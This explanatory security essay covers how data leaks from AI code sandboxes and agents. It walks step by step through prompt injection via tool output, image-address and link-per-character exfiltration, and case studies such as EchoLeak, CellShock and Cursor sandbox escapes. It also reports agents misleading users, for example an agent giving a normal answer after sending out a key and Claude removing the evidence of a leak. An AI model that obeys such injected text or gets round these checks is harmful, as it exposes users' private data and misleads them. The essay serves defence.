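Willison (2024), in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, quotes OpenAI's bug bounty rules, which exclude running code inside the code interpreter's sandbox because it is "an intended product feature". Anyone who reports running code outside the sandbox must include details of the system it ran on. The rules describe what those details look like inside the sandbox so that researchers can recognise a false alarm.

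This is reasonable, since a code interpreter that refused to run code and print the result would be useless. The service works as intended when the analyst prints her own payroll. It also works as intended when a customer prints a confidential price list that a company left in its assistant's sandbox, but the company then has a leak. The vendor probably can't tell these cases apart because it doesn't know which files the company wants its customers to see, so preventing the leak is the company's responsibility.

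The Gemini case makes the distinction clearer because one file contained both kinds of data. The researchers extracted the source code and the confidential definitions together, by the same method. Only the definitions were a leak, because Google had agreed to let outsiders see the source code but not the definitions.

The same test applies to anyone else who receives the output. If the company keeps full logs of the payroll session, its support staff may be able to read salaries that the analyst was allowed to see but they were not.

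### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

The most reliable control is to keep out of the sandbox any data its users aren't allowed to see. Much of this depends on the sandbox image, the prepared set of files from which each new sandbox starts. Whatever an operator puts in the image is available to every user who can run code and read the output.

Credentials are the easiest to remove. With the network fully off, the code can't log in to any outside service, so it usually has no use for a password or access key. Programs often receive these secrets as environment variables, which are settings that any code in the program can read and print. A developer who runs commands on an ordinary work computer should therefore start them with a clean set of variables.

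If a job needs a connection, a proxy can again supply the credential from outside. In OpenAI's hosted shell, the model and the container receive only a placeholder, and a proxy substitutes the real value when a request goes to an approved destination. Code that prints its settings then reveals only the placeholder. But the secret could reach the container if the approved service repeats the request in its reply and the proxy doesn't remove the secret. OpenAI's example sends a dummy secret to a test site that repeats requests, so developers should check whether the secret comes back before they use a real one.

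Keeping users' data private from one another requires separate sandboxes. Anthropic ties each container to a workspace, a division of a developer's account, not to an individual customer of that developer. An application that serves many customers from one workspace must therefore track which container belongs to which customer. If it reuses one customer's container for another, the second customer's code can print the first customer's files. Deleting the files may not be enough, because in newer versions of Anthropic's tool, values in Python's memory can also persist between requests. Starting a new container for each customer is safer. OpenAI also lets developers delete a container as soon as a job is done.

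Proprietary files are harder to find because the operator may not know they are there. Google had reviewed its sandbox, but the build process added the definitions automatically. Operators should inspect the finished image as well as the source files. They can use the researchers' method of running code in the sandbox to list every file it can read, then unpacking the large ones and searching them for internal names. Compiling code does not hide its contents. Operators should repeat the inspection for every new build, because a change elsewhere in the company can alter what the build adds.

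None of this protects data that the job requires. To chart the payroll, the code needs it in the sandbox, though perhaps not all of it. Xu and colleagues suggest putting large tables in a database and letting the model fetch only the rows it needs. That keeps the model's context small, but the whole database is still in the container, where hostile code can print any of it. The analyst would be better protected if she removed the detail before uploading the file. If her chart needs only monthly staff costs, she can upload twelve totals instead of 500 salaries, so hostile code cannot print what Jones earns.

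## What the model and its display do with returned results

Once hostile code has printed the payroll, the rows are in the model's context, but the supplier can't see them until something outside the sandbox sends them on. Usually the printed text changes what the model does next, and then one of the model's tools, or the application that displays its answer, contacts a server that the supplier controls.

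### Printed text that misleads or instructs the model

The model learns what happened in the sandbox only from the text that the harness returns. If a program prints "500 rows checked, no errors" after reading 200 of them, the model will probably tell the analyst that the check succeeded. A hostile package could raise the listed prices of the supplier's competitors by 3% before printing a comparison, and the model would have little reason to doubt the result. In both cases the analyst gets a wrong answer, although no data leaks.

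Printed text can also work as a prompt injection. This matters most when the attacker controls a package, which can run code in the sandbox but may have no access to the model's web search or email. The package could print, in the style of a routine chart library notice, that the chart will display correctly only if the answer includes a certain image. If the model includes it, the package's author can use the image to get data out of the sandbox.

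An attacker who uses email or a web page has to write the instructions in advance, and a filter might find them. Code can assemble them while it runs, so a scan of the uploaded files would show nothing suspicious. The code can also read the payroll first, pick out the three highest salaries and encode them, so that the model only has to copy a finished line of text.

Several demonstrations show what text returned by a tool can make a model do, although they used web pages, not sandbox output. Crosley's *Silent Egress* describes a February 2026 paper in which an agent fetched a page whose title contained hidden instructions. The agent sent the user's API key to an outside server, then gave the user a normal, helpful answer reporting that it had finished its task.

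Injected text can also change the code that a model runs. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Rehberger asked Anthropic's programming agent to summarise a web page and got it to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of his attempts. The model refused to run a program he supplied, and he exploited that refusal to get the attacker's code to run. Anthropic told him that the behaviour was as designed.

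The effect can outlast the session. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), a security company's report on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, describes a web page whose hidden text made Copilot save an attacker's instruction to its permanent memory. The user had asked only for a summary and received a plausible one. The instruction applied to every later conversation, even after a password change, until the user deleted it. If sandbox output could trigger a similar memory tool, one bad run could affect later sessions in which the analyst never opens the supplier's file.

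### How often injected instructions succeed

AI companies now publish injection test results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that measures how often hidden instructions succeed within a set number of attempts. Schneier quotes the main results in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The news site VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for two earlier models, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers OpenAI's tests.

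| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests with hidden instructions | Not stated | 3.77% on average |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with an attacker that adapts | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards |
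| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |

Prompt injections are much more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed about 99% of the time. The lower measured figure suggests that the model resists some attacks however often they are repeated and fails against others after fairly few attempts.

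Hostile code in a sandbox can try repeatedly, because a session often includes several runs and the code can print different wording in each one. Fifteen attempts in one long session is plausible. An attacker using email would have to send another message for each new attempt and wait for the user to ask about it.

None of the figures isolates the printed output of a code interpreter, though the coding tests are probably the closest match. Comparing results from different system cards is also risky. Opus 4.8 appears much less resistant to attacks in coding tests than the older Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attempts, but this is most likely because the newer test was harder. In OpenAI's tests, attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol only about 0.05% of the time, far less often than instructions hidden in emails, files or tool responses.

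The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the model's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. This is a strong result, but the headline overstates it. Even if the 129 were a random sample, attacks could work in about 2% of similar scenarios. Rehberger's 80% also shows that one skilled person tailoring an attack to one product can do far better than a benchmark average.

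Willison argues that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. Even at a success rate of 0.2%, instructions hidden in a package would work on about 20 of every 10,000 users. Operators therefore still have to control what the model can do after an injection succeeds.

### A leak through an image address

Chat applications usually display answers written in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. To show an image, the model writes its web address, and the user's browser requests it automatically. The address can contain data as well as a destination. In the payroll run, a leak would work like this:

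1. The chart program reads the payroll and prints an image address on the supplier's server, such as example.com/jones-48200.png. It also prints a notice asking for the image to appear in the answer.
2. The harness returns the printed text, and the model copies the address into its answer.
3. The application turns the answer into a formatted page.
4. The analyst's browser requests the image from the supplier's server, which records the address and with it Jones's salary.

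The sandbox has sent nothing, so its network log is empty. The request comes from the analyst's own computer, where ordinary web browsing produces thousands like it. If the server returns a transparent image one pixel wide, she won't see anything unusual.

An image address can carry far more data than a DNS lookup. Many web servers accept addresses of about 8,000 characters, which hold roughly 6,000 bytes in base64. That is enough for 150 rows, so four images could carry the whole payroll. A model might make mistakes when copying such long strings, but the three highest salaries would fit in a short one.

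An ordinary link can carry the same data, but someone has to click it. Rehberger of Embrace The Red reported the automatic version to OpenAI in early 2023, according to the site's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Dozens of AI products have since had the same flaw. The best-documented recent cases, described below, show how a display or a tool can carry data out, but none began in a code sandbox.

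### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files, by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack got past three safeguards in turn.

The email evaded Microsoft's classifier, a program that tries to recognise prompt injections, by addressing its requests to the human reader, as an ordinary business message would. It also asked that replies not mention it. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the email along with the relevant documents and followed its instructions.

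Copilot could not send email itself, so the attacker had it write a link with the confidential data in the address. Microsoft filtered links out of Copilot's answers, but the filter recognised only the usual Markdown form. It missed links that put a short label in the text and the address separately at the end.

The attacker then replaced the link with an image so that the employee would not have to click. The page's content security policy, which lists the servers from which the browser may load images and other material, would have blocked an image loaded directly from the attacker's server. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched web addresses on request. The browser requested the image through that service, which then requested it from the attacker's server, passing on the confidential data in the address.

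Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. The company had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production system. That claim seems too strong, given Rehberger's report to OpenAI two years earlier and the lack of any known victim.

The attack is called "zero-click", although the employee still has to ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email. Output from a sandboxed program would not need that step, since the model normally reads it straight away.

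### SearchLeak and CoSnitch

About a year after the EchoLeak fix, another attack used a different Microsoft service to get past the same kind of policy. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes a link to Microsoft's website with a search query in it. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot's enterprise search treated the query as instructions, searched the employee's mailbox and wrote an image address containing the title of an email. Email titles often include login codes, so the leak could give an attacker access to an account.

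Microsoft converted such answers to plain text to make them harmless, but only after Copilot had finished writing them. Copilot displays an answer as it writes it, so the browser had already requested the image before the conversion. The content security policy allowed requests to Bing, whose search-by-image feature fetched the picture from the attacker's server and so sent the email's title there. Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, critical and has patched it.

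CoSnitch, which did not need an image, affected Copilot Personal, a consumer product that can connect to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. A link opened Copilot with the attacker's prompt already filled in, and an undocumented setting in the address ran the prompt without further action by the user. Varonis learned of the setting from a Copilot response that explained why prompts could not run automatically.

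Following the prompt, Copilot searched the user's email, put the result in a web address and requested the page at that address to summarise it. The request, made with Copilot's ordinary page-fetching tool, sent the data to the attacker even if the user closed the tab at once. Blocking images or showing the answer as plain text would not have stopped the leak, because it did not depend on the display.

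Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone exploited it. A page from United Nations University identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-24301 and gives it a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

### Claude's web-fetch tool

Anthropic designed Claude's page-fetching tool to prevent this kind of leak. The tool refuses addresses that Claude has composed, so an attacker can't extract private data by telling the model to add it to an address and visit it. Willison (2026) described how Ayush Paul got round this rule. The tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, so Paul built a website with one link for each letter of the alphabet, which let Claude spell out private data by following links in order.

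Paul's site carried his claim that an AI assistant had to identify its user by finding that user's profile, one letter at a time. Claude did this by choosing links, and the server recorded its choices. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, all from Claude's memory of earlier conversations. The site showed the instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the page would have seen nothing wrong.

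Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally and paid no reward. It fixed the problem by stopping the tool from following links found on fetched pages, so Claude can no longer browse freely from one page to the next.

The documentation had listed the permission ten months earlier. As Willison (2025) quoted it, the tool accepted addresses from user messages, earlier searches and fetches, and "client-side tool results" (the output of tools the developer runs). It rejected addresses from Anthropic's own code execution containers, so if a program in one of them printed an address containing the payroll, the tool would not visit it.

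Developers who run the sandbox themselves would apparently not get the same protection. For example, the output of Anthropic's Bash tool comes back from the developer's application, so it counts as a client-side result. Under the rule as Willison quoted it, Claude could fetch an address that hostile code had printed in that output. The same would be true if an application pasted sandbox output into the user's message. Developers should therefore check how the fetch tool classifies their sandbox's output before using the two together.

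Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* acknowledges a remaining risk and suggests limiting the number of fetches, restricting them to safe domains or switching the tool off. A limit on fetches helps only if each address can carry little data. Five unrestricted addresses could carry the entire payroll, whereas five that reveal one letter each would give away only a name like "Jones".

### Trusted domains that pass data on

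In several of these attacks, the browser contacted only a server on the operator's list of trusted domains, and that server passed the data on. Willison has collected other cases in which a trusted domain stored the data or no longer belonged to the company that had approved it. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes a chain of flaws in the Claude app that included an open redirect, a page on a trusted site that forwards visitors to any address an attacker chooses. Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052* describes a simpler mistake in Claude Code, which checked only whether a domain's name began with a trusted one.

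| Product | What the list trusted | Why data could still leave | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | A Teams service | It fetched any address it received | Fixed in May 2025 |
| Salesforce Agentforce (ForcedLeak) | A domain for Salesforce images | The domain had expired, so researchers registered it | Fixed |
| Google Antigravity | webhook.site | Anyone can use the site to record requests | Known issue in November 2025 |
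| Superhuman AI | docs.google.com | An image request could fill in an attacker's Google Form | Fixed |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (SearchLeak) | Bing | Its image search fetched any address it received | Fixed |
| Claude app (Claudy Day) | A site with an open redirect | The site forwarded visitors elsewhere | Partly fixed when published |
| Claude Code | Names beginning with a trusted domain | An attacker could register a longer name with the same beginning | Fixed in version 1.0.111 |

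A reviewer of such a list has to check what each server does with a request, as well as who owns it. A server is unsafe if it fetches from or forwards to addresses a stranger supplies, or stores data where a stranger can read it. Large companies' domains often fail this test because they host so many services. The reviewer has to repeat the check because a domain can expire and a safe site can add a new feature.

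### Previews and terminals

When a message contains a link, messaging applications such as Slack and Telegram can also fetch the page automatically to show a preview. PromptArmor warns that an ordinary link written by a model can therefore leak data without a click, and found that the agent OpenClaw was exposed by default when people used it through Telegram. If the analyst's assistant posted its answer in a Slack channel, the preview request for a link containing the payroll could reach the supplier before anyone read the message.

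Willison (2024) passes on Rehberger's advice that applications posting to Slack can prevent leaks through link previews by turning previews off with two settings in each message. This is easy if the application doesn't need previews, and it works even if the model has followed hostile instructions, because the application chooses the settings.

Email can leak data in the same way. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without approval. When the user opened one of these emails, images in it made requests to outside servers. An attacker could use those requests to steal OneDrive download links that worked without a password. Limiting the length of image addresses would not have helped much, because one short link gave access to a whole file.

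Code interpreters often let a program produce an HTML web page, and some applications display it in a pane beside the chat. Hostile code can make requests through the page in many ways, since it can load fonts, style sheets and scripts from other servers as well as images, and a script can control what is sent. Some interpreters also display a program's return value as HTML. The payroll could then leak without the model copying or even reading it.

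An application can keep an HTML preview from sending data out by showing it in an isolated frame whose policy blocks all outside requests. This breaks pages that load a chart library from the web, so the application has to supply common libraries itself. A safer but less useful option is to render the page as an image on a machine without network access and show only the image. Neither protection applies once the analyst downloads the page and opens it herself. A formula in a downloaded spreadsheet may likewise fetch an image when she opens the file.

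Programming agents often show results in a terminal, a text window that also interprets control characters. These invisible characters can change colours, move the cursor or erase text on the screen. A program could print an instruction to the model and then erase it, so the model receives the instruction but the user never sees it. Control characters can also create links whose visible text differs from the real address, and some terminals let printed text replace the clipboard's contents.

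A terminal does not normally fetch images from the web, so the main danger is that control characters in the output mislead the person who approves the agent's actions. The harness can prevent this by removing these characters, or showing them as visible symbols, before output reaches the screen. Line breaks and tabs can stay. The harness has to treat error messages and file names the same way, because hostile code can put control characters there too.

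### Which controls work where

Blocking all remote images is the simplest control, and the analyst in the payroll run would lose nothing by it. Her chart reaches the application as a file from the harness, so the answer doesn't need an image from another server. Microsoft did much the same for Bing Chat in May 2023, using a content security policy to stop it from loading images generally. According to Embrace The Red, this followed a report from Rehberger. Blocking remote images would also have stopped the automatic leaks in EchoLeak and SearchLeak, regardless of which Microsoft services forwarded the requests.

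A content security policy with a list of approved image servers is weaker for the reasons in the table, but it is still worth having as a second barrier in case the application fails to remove an image. The policy only governs requests from the page in the user's browser, so it does not affect a fetch by the model's own tool, as in CoSnitch, or a preview that a messaging company's server generates.

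Showing output as plain text stops both images and HTML from rendering, provided the application does it before the browser receives any of the text. Varonis draws this lesson from SearchLeak and recommends treating even a half-finished answer as untrusted. Plain text is a sensible default for printed sandbox output because most programs print numbers and tables that need no formatting. The analyst could still copy a hostile address into her browser, but she would see the whole address first.

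The model's answers often need links, and OpenAI checks each address. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a list of reputable sites was not enough, because many such sites redirect visitors elsewhere and strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to ignore them. OpenAI instead runs a crawler that records public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT can automatically load an address that the crawler has already seen. For any other address, it has to try a different site or warn the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

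This is a strong defence against the payroll leak, because no crawler would have seen an address that contains Jones's salary. It applies equally to images and to pages that the model fetches. The warning is weaker, because a user could recognise "jones-48200" in an address but probably not the same text in base64.

Data can still leak a little at a time under this rule. An attacker can publish 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, wait for the crawler to record them, and then tell the model to spell out the data by opening them one character at a time. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes a similar method, called ZombieAgent, which used one link per character to get around an earlier version of ChatGPT's restrictions. OpenAI responded by restricting which links from emails ChatGPT may open.

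Each visit to one of 36 pages reveals about five bits. Spelling out "jones48200" takes ten visits, and the whole payroll would take about 20,000. Rehberger points out that an attacker could speed this up by publishing thousands of pages. With 1,296 pages, enough for every pair of characters, "jones48200" would take five visits and the payroll about 10,000. The rule therefore protects the full file fairly well, but not one person's salary or a short password.

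Rehberger suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, or briefly storing the page so that a second visit sends no request. Either measure would stop the leak of "48200" at the second zero, but an attacker could get around it by publishing a separate set of pages for each digit position. Capping the number of previously unvisited pages the agent can open would limit this workaround too, though it would also restrict ordinary research.

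A company also has to apply its controls in every application that displays answers. OpenAI added its first check on image addresses in December 2023, but Rehberger found that its macOS and iOS applications lacked it. An analyst who was protected in her browser could have been exposed when she opened the same conversation on her phone.

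## Generated files that act after leaving the sandbox

A file that does nothing inside the sandbox can cause harm once somebody opens it elsewhere. This kind of harm is called deferred execution. Code in the sandbox writes a file, which the rules permit, and a program with more rights, such as Excel, a web browser or a code editor, later opens or runs it. That program normally has a network connection and can read whatever its user can read, so switching off the sandbox's network doesn't restrict it.

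Suppose the analyst asks for her staff-cost chart in a workbook. Hostile code could fill a spare cell with a formula that makes Excel fetch a picture from the supplier's server, with Jones's salary in the address. Excel sends the request only when the analyst opens the file at her desk, outside the sandbox. This leak resembles the one through images in a chat display, but the chat application's link checks and content security policy don't apply to Excel.

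### CellShock

PromptArmor's *CellShock* demonstrates a leak through a formula in Claude for Excel, an add-in that lets Claude read and edit a user's open workbook. PromptArmor documented the attack on 18 November 2025, when the add-in was in private beta.

The victim builds a confidential financial model in a new workbook, then copies in industry growth statistics from an outside source for comparison. The copied sheet contains instructions for Claude in blue text on a blue background. They describe a fake private tool that draws pictures of spreadsheet data. To use it, Claude is supposed to insert Excel's IMAGE function with the attacker's web address and put a summary of the workbook at the end of that address.

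The instructions take effect when the user asks for a visualization, a natural request for such a comparison. Claude then asks for permission under the heading "Add visualization", saying only that it wants to "set a cell range". The user agrees, and Claude writes the formula into an empty cell. Excel immediately requests the picture, a single white pixel, and the request delivers revenue projections, cash flow growth and operating margins to the attacker's server log.

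In some runs Claude also removed the evidence. It checked the cell before the picture had loaded, concluded that the formula had failed and replaced it with an ordinary chart, but the request had already gone out. The finished workbook showed no sign of the leak, so a company that wants to trace such leaks needs a record of every edit. The add-in can keep one in a separate sheet if the user turns this on, but Claude writes that record itself, and injected instructions might interfere with it.

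Excel can warn users before a workbook contacts an outside service, but PromptArmor found at least five situations in which it doesn't. For example, no warning appears if the user created the workbook on their own computer, as the victim did here, or has marked the document or its folder as trusted.

Anthropic had improved the approval prompt by the time PromptArmor retested the add-in on 24 November. The new prompt could warn that a formula would contact an outside server, but it didn't always appear, and PromptArmor suspected that a language model was deciding when to show it. The prompt also failed to display invisible Unicode characters, which can encode data, so an address could look harmless and still contain the figures. Anthropic had also made Opus 4.5 the default model, and it resisted injections much better, but the original attack still worked on Sonnet 4.5, which remained available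 to users.

PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials*, a later report on a similar product, describes Anthropic's improved prompt as a red warning that shows the full formula. It doesn't mention another test with invisible characters. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude for Excel* lists the functions that trigger a confirmation, including IMAGE and WEBSERVICE. HYPERLINK isn't on the list, although PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* says it can leak data if the user clicks the link.

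The help page also says to use the add-in only with trusted spreadsheets and lists vendor files among the ones to avoid. A newer edition of Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* keeps that warning. The advice is sound, but the analyst's task is to compare her payroll with a vendor's file, so she couldn't follow it and still use the add-in for the job.

### Ramp Sheets

PromptArmor found almost the same weakness in a spreadsheet from the finance company Ramp, which has its own AI assistant. The hidden text was white on white, and the assistant again inserted an IMAGE formula with financial data in the address. Ramp's assistant did not ask for approval.

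PromptArmor reported the problem on 19 February 2026 and had to follow up twice. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March and explained that the report had arrived while the company was changing disclosure programmes. It said it had fixed the problem on 16 March.

Claude's and Ramp's users both lost their data, even though Claude, unlike Ramp, showed an approval prompt. A prompt that hides the formula gives the user almost nothing to judge. Prompts can also be too infrequent. According to PromptArmor, GPT for Excel and Sheets asks for approval once per session and then allows further edits, so a user who approves a harmless change early on may also be approving a harmful one later.

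PromptArmor sells a service that monitors other companies' AI features, so it benefits from alarming findings. But the central claim is well supported. Both vendors changed their products after its reports, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own testing found cases where Claude could leak sensitive information through formulas.

### Workbooks that a sandbox produces

Both assistants edited workbooks that were already open and connected to the internet, so the formula sent the data out as soon as it was inserted. A code interpreter instead creates a workbook with a software library and returns it as a download, which PromptArmor didn't test. The last step, where the formula sends the data, should work the same way because Excel processes a formula the same way regardless of who wrote it, but the earlier steps differ.

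Some of the differences help the attacker. A hostile package can add the formula itself without persuading a model, and adding one cell to a generated file triggers no approval prompt. Code also encodes data without copying errors. It could put a formula beside each of the payroll's 500 rows, with about 40 bytes of data in each address. Or it could write a formula that builds the address from other cells only when Excel calculates it. A scan of the file would then find no salaries in any web address, and the formula could also send figures the analyst typed in after downloading the workbook.

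Windows attaches a tag called the Mark of the Web to files downloaded from the internet, and Office first opens tagged files in a restricted, read-only view. A downloaded workbook with a harmful formula carries this tag, so the analyst would have to enable editing before anything could leak. PromptArmor argues that such older protections don't apply to AI in spreadsheets because the dangerous content is only text in a cell. That is true of hidden instructions to a model, but not of harmful formulas in downloaded workbooks.

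She probably would, because she asked for the file and wants to use it. The tag may also be missing if an agent writes the workbook directly into a folder on her computer, because nothing was downloaded. A leak from a generated workbook is therefore plausible, though probably less automatic than in CellShock.

### Files that run code

Formulas are a fairly mild form of active content, which is anything in a file that makes the program opening it take an action. Macros, small programs stored inside Office documents, have spread malware for decades, and Microsoft now blocks them by default in files from the internet. Claude for Excel doesn't support macros, but sandboxed code may be able to write a workbook that contains them.

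Web pages and SVG files can contain scripts. An SVG file describes a drawing in text and is easy to mistake for an ordinary picture. A browser doesn't run the file's scripts when a web page displays it as an image, but it can run them if the user opens the file directly.

Serialized objects, which are a program's data saved for later use, can be more dangerous. The code in the pickle file that gave Zenity's researcher a connection out of Claude's sandbox would have run just as easily on a user's own computer. A data scientist who asks an assistant to train a small model and save it might well receive a pickle file.

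| File | What it can do when someone opens it | Safer file to return |
|---|---|---|
| Workbook with formulas | Request web addresses | Workbook with values only |
| Workbook with macros | Run a program, if the settings or the user allow it | Workbook without macros |
| HTML page | Run scripts and contact servers | Picture of the page |
| SVG drawing | Run scripts when opened directly in a browser | PNG picture |
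| Pickle | Run code while loading | JSON, or CSV with precautions |

The safest choice is an inert format, which gives the receiving program data to display but no actions to take. A PNG is enough for the analyst's chart. Code can still hide data in a PNG, but opening the file won't normally send that data anywhere.

CSV files need precautions even though they are plain text, because Excel treats a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula. The harness can prevent this by adding a character that makes Excel read such cells as text, but the extra character may cause problems for other programs that use the file.

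If the user needs a richer format, the harness can remove the active content. Searching for forbidden functions is the weaker method, because the list has to include every function that can contact a server, and spreadsheet makers keep adding new ones. The harness could instead permit only known arithmetic functions such as SUM, or copy just the values into a new workbook, which drops all formulas, macros and external links. That workbook would be enough for the analyst, who only wants a chart, but useless to a banker who asked for a working financial model. The cleaning program should run in its own sandbox, since a hostile file might exploit a flaw in it.

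People can also open a suspicious file in a second sandbox that has no network connection and contains nothing else of value. A harmful formula could not send its request from there. This works well for viewing a file, but it offers no protection once the user moves the original to her own computer to work on it.

### Project files that editors and tools run

Programming agents expose their users to deferred execution more directly, because there is often no download step. The agent and the developer share a workspace, the folder that holds the project. *Workspace trust*, part of Docker's documentation for its agent sandboxes, says that by default the agent's changes appear immediately on the host, the developer's own computer.

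A project folder contains many files that control what other programs run. Build scripts turn source code into a finished program, and editor settings can start tasks when a developer opens the folder. Git, which most developers use to record changes, can run commands called hooks whenever someone saves a version. This ordinary automation becomes a problem when a restricted agent writes the instructions and an unrestricted program carries them out.

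*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways around the sandboxes of popular programming agents: the one built into the code editor Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The security company Pillar, where all three researchers work, published the findings in July 2026.

| Product | What went wrong | What the attack depended on | Status |
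|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The editor ran a Python interpreter that the agent had replaced | Written file | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Cursor | The agent stored Git settings under a name that the write rule didn't cover | Written file | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The editor ran hooks from a settings file that the agent had written | Written file | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | A task ran when the user reopened the project | Written file | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity; Pillar reports no fix |
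| Codex CLI | A command on the "safe" list could overwrite Git's settings | Command rule, then a written file | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | The agent could give orders to Docker Desktop | Local service | Fixed in Cursor only |
| Antigravity | The sandbox allowed every system feature it didn't forbid | Operating-system rule | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity; Pillar reports no fix |

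Pillar groups the causes into four failure modes: sandboxes that forbid a list of dangerous operations and allow the rest, workspace settings that are really code, commands that a product trusts by name, and powerful local services outside the sandbox. The four findings about written files all belong to the workspace settings group. They matter most for a sandbox without a network, because none of them needs a connection from inside it. The harmful code runs later on the host, with the developer's internet access.

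The Docker finding works only when the sandbox's network access is switched on. Docker Desktop runs containers on a developer's computer, and its background service has far more rights than the agent. Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, got the service to open the user's home folder for the agent. Pillar's summary table marks the issue as fixed, but it is fixed only in Cursor. OpenAI paid for the report but classed it as informational, because its current rules deny access to such services unless the user allows it. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already covered the risk.

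The operating-system flaw in Antigravity also had preconditions. According to *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* (Lisichkin, 2026), the user must have turned off Secure Mode, which is on by default, and let the agent run commands without asking.

### An interpreter that the agent replaced

The first Cursor flaw in the table shows how a permitted write becomes an escape. Many Python projects have a virtual environment, a folder that holds the project's libraries and its own interpreter (the program that runs Python code). When a developer opens a project, an extension that comes with Cursor looks for these environments and runs each one's interpreter to find out its Python version.

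The agent could write anywhere in the project, including in that folder, but the extension ran outside the sandbox. Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, describes the steps:

1. Hostile instructions tell the agent to replace the interpreter with a small program. If the project has no virtual environment, the agent can create one.
2. The extension finds the environment and runs the replacement, expecting a version number.
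3. The replacement carries out the attacker's commands with the developer's full rights.
4. It then starts the real interpreter, so the extension gets a correct answer and nothing appears to be wrong.

If the analyst worked in such an editor, the replacement could read the payroll from her disk and send it to the supplier. It could also take passwords and files that printed output could not have revealed, because she had never put them in the sandbox.

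The extension recognises a virtual environment by the files in it, whatever the folder's name, so blocking writes to the folders that usually hold environments wouldn't have helped. Lisichkin confirmed this in February 2026 with folders called "data_cache" and "build_output". He recommended switching off the automatic search or preventing the agent from creating the files that make up an environment. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.1.2. GitHub gave the flaw a severity score of 7.7 out of 10.

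### When a written file takes effect

The other written-file attacks worked similarly but took effect at different moments. In Antigravity, the task ran only when the user reopened the project. The product's write rules protected several sensitive files in the settings folder, but not the one that defines tasks. *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains that the injected instructions ended by having the agent politely ask the user to restart the editor.

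Cursor's hooks gave the user much less time, because one type runs as soon as the agent finishes its turn. The editor also accepted hook settings in the format of another product, Claude Code. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, suggests that compatibility features like this are easy to overlook because vendors concentrate on protecting their own settings folder. GitHub's advisory gave the flaw, CVE-2026-48124, a severity score of 8.5.

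The Git flaw also needed no action from the user. Cursor's sandbox blocked writes to Git's settings file at its usual location. But as *Git directories do not have to be called .git* (Cohen, 2026) points out, Git can keep its settings in a folder with a different name, and the rule didn't cover that folder. Cursor's Git extension automatically detected the new project history and used Git to check its status. Git then ran a helper program named in the settings.

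A developer who reviews all changes before restarting the editor might catch the Antigravity task. That review doesn't protect her against a hook that runs at the end of the turn, because the command may finish before she has read anything.

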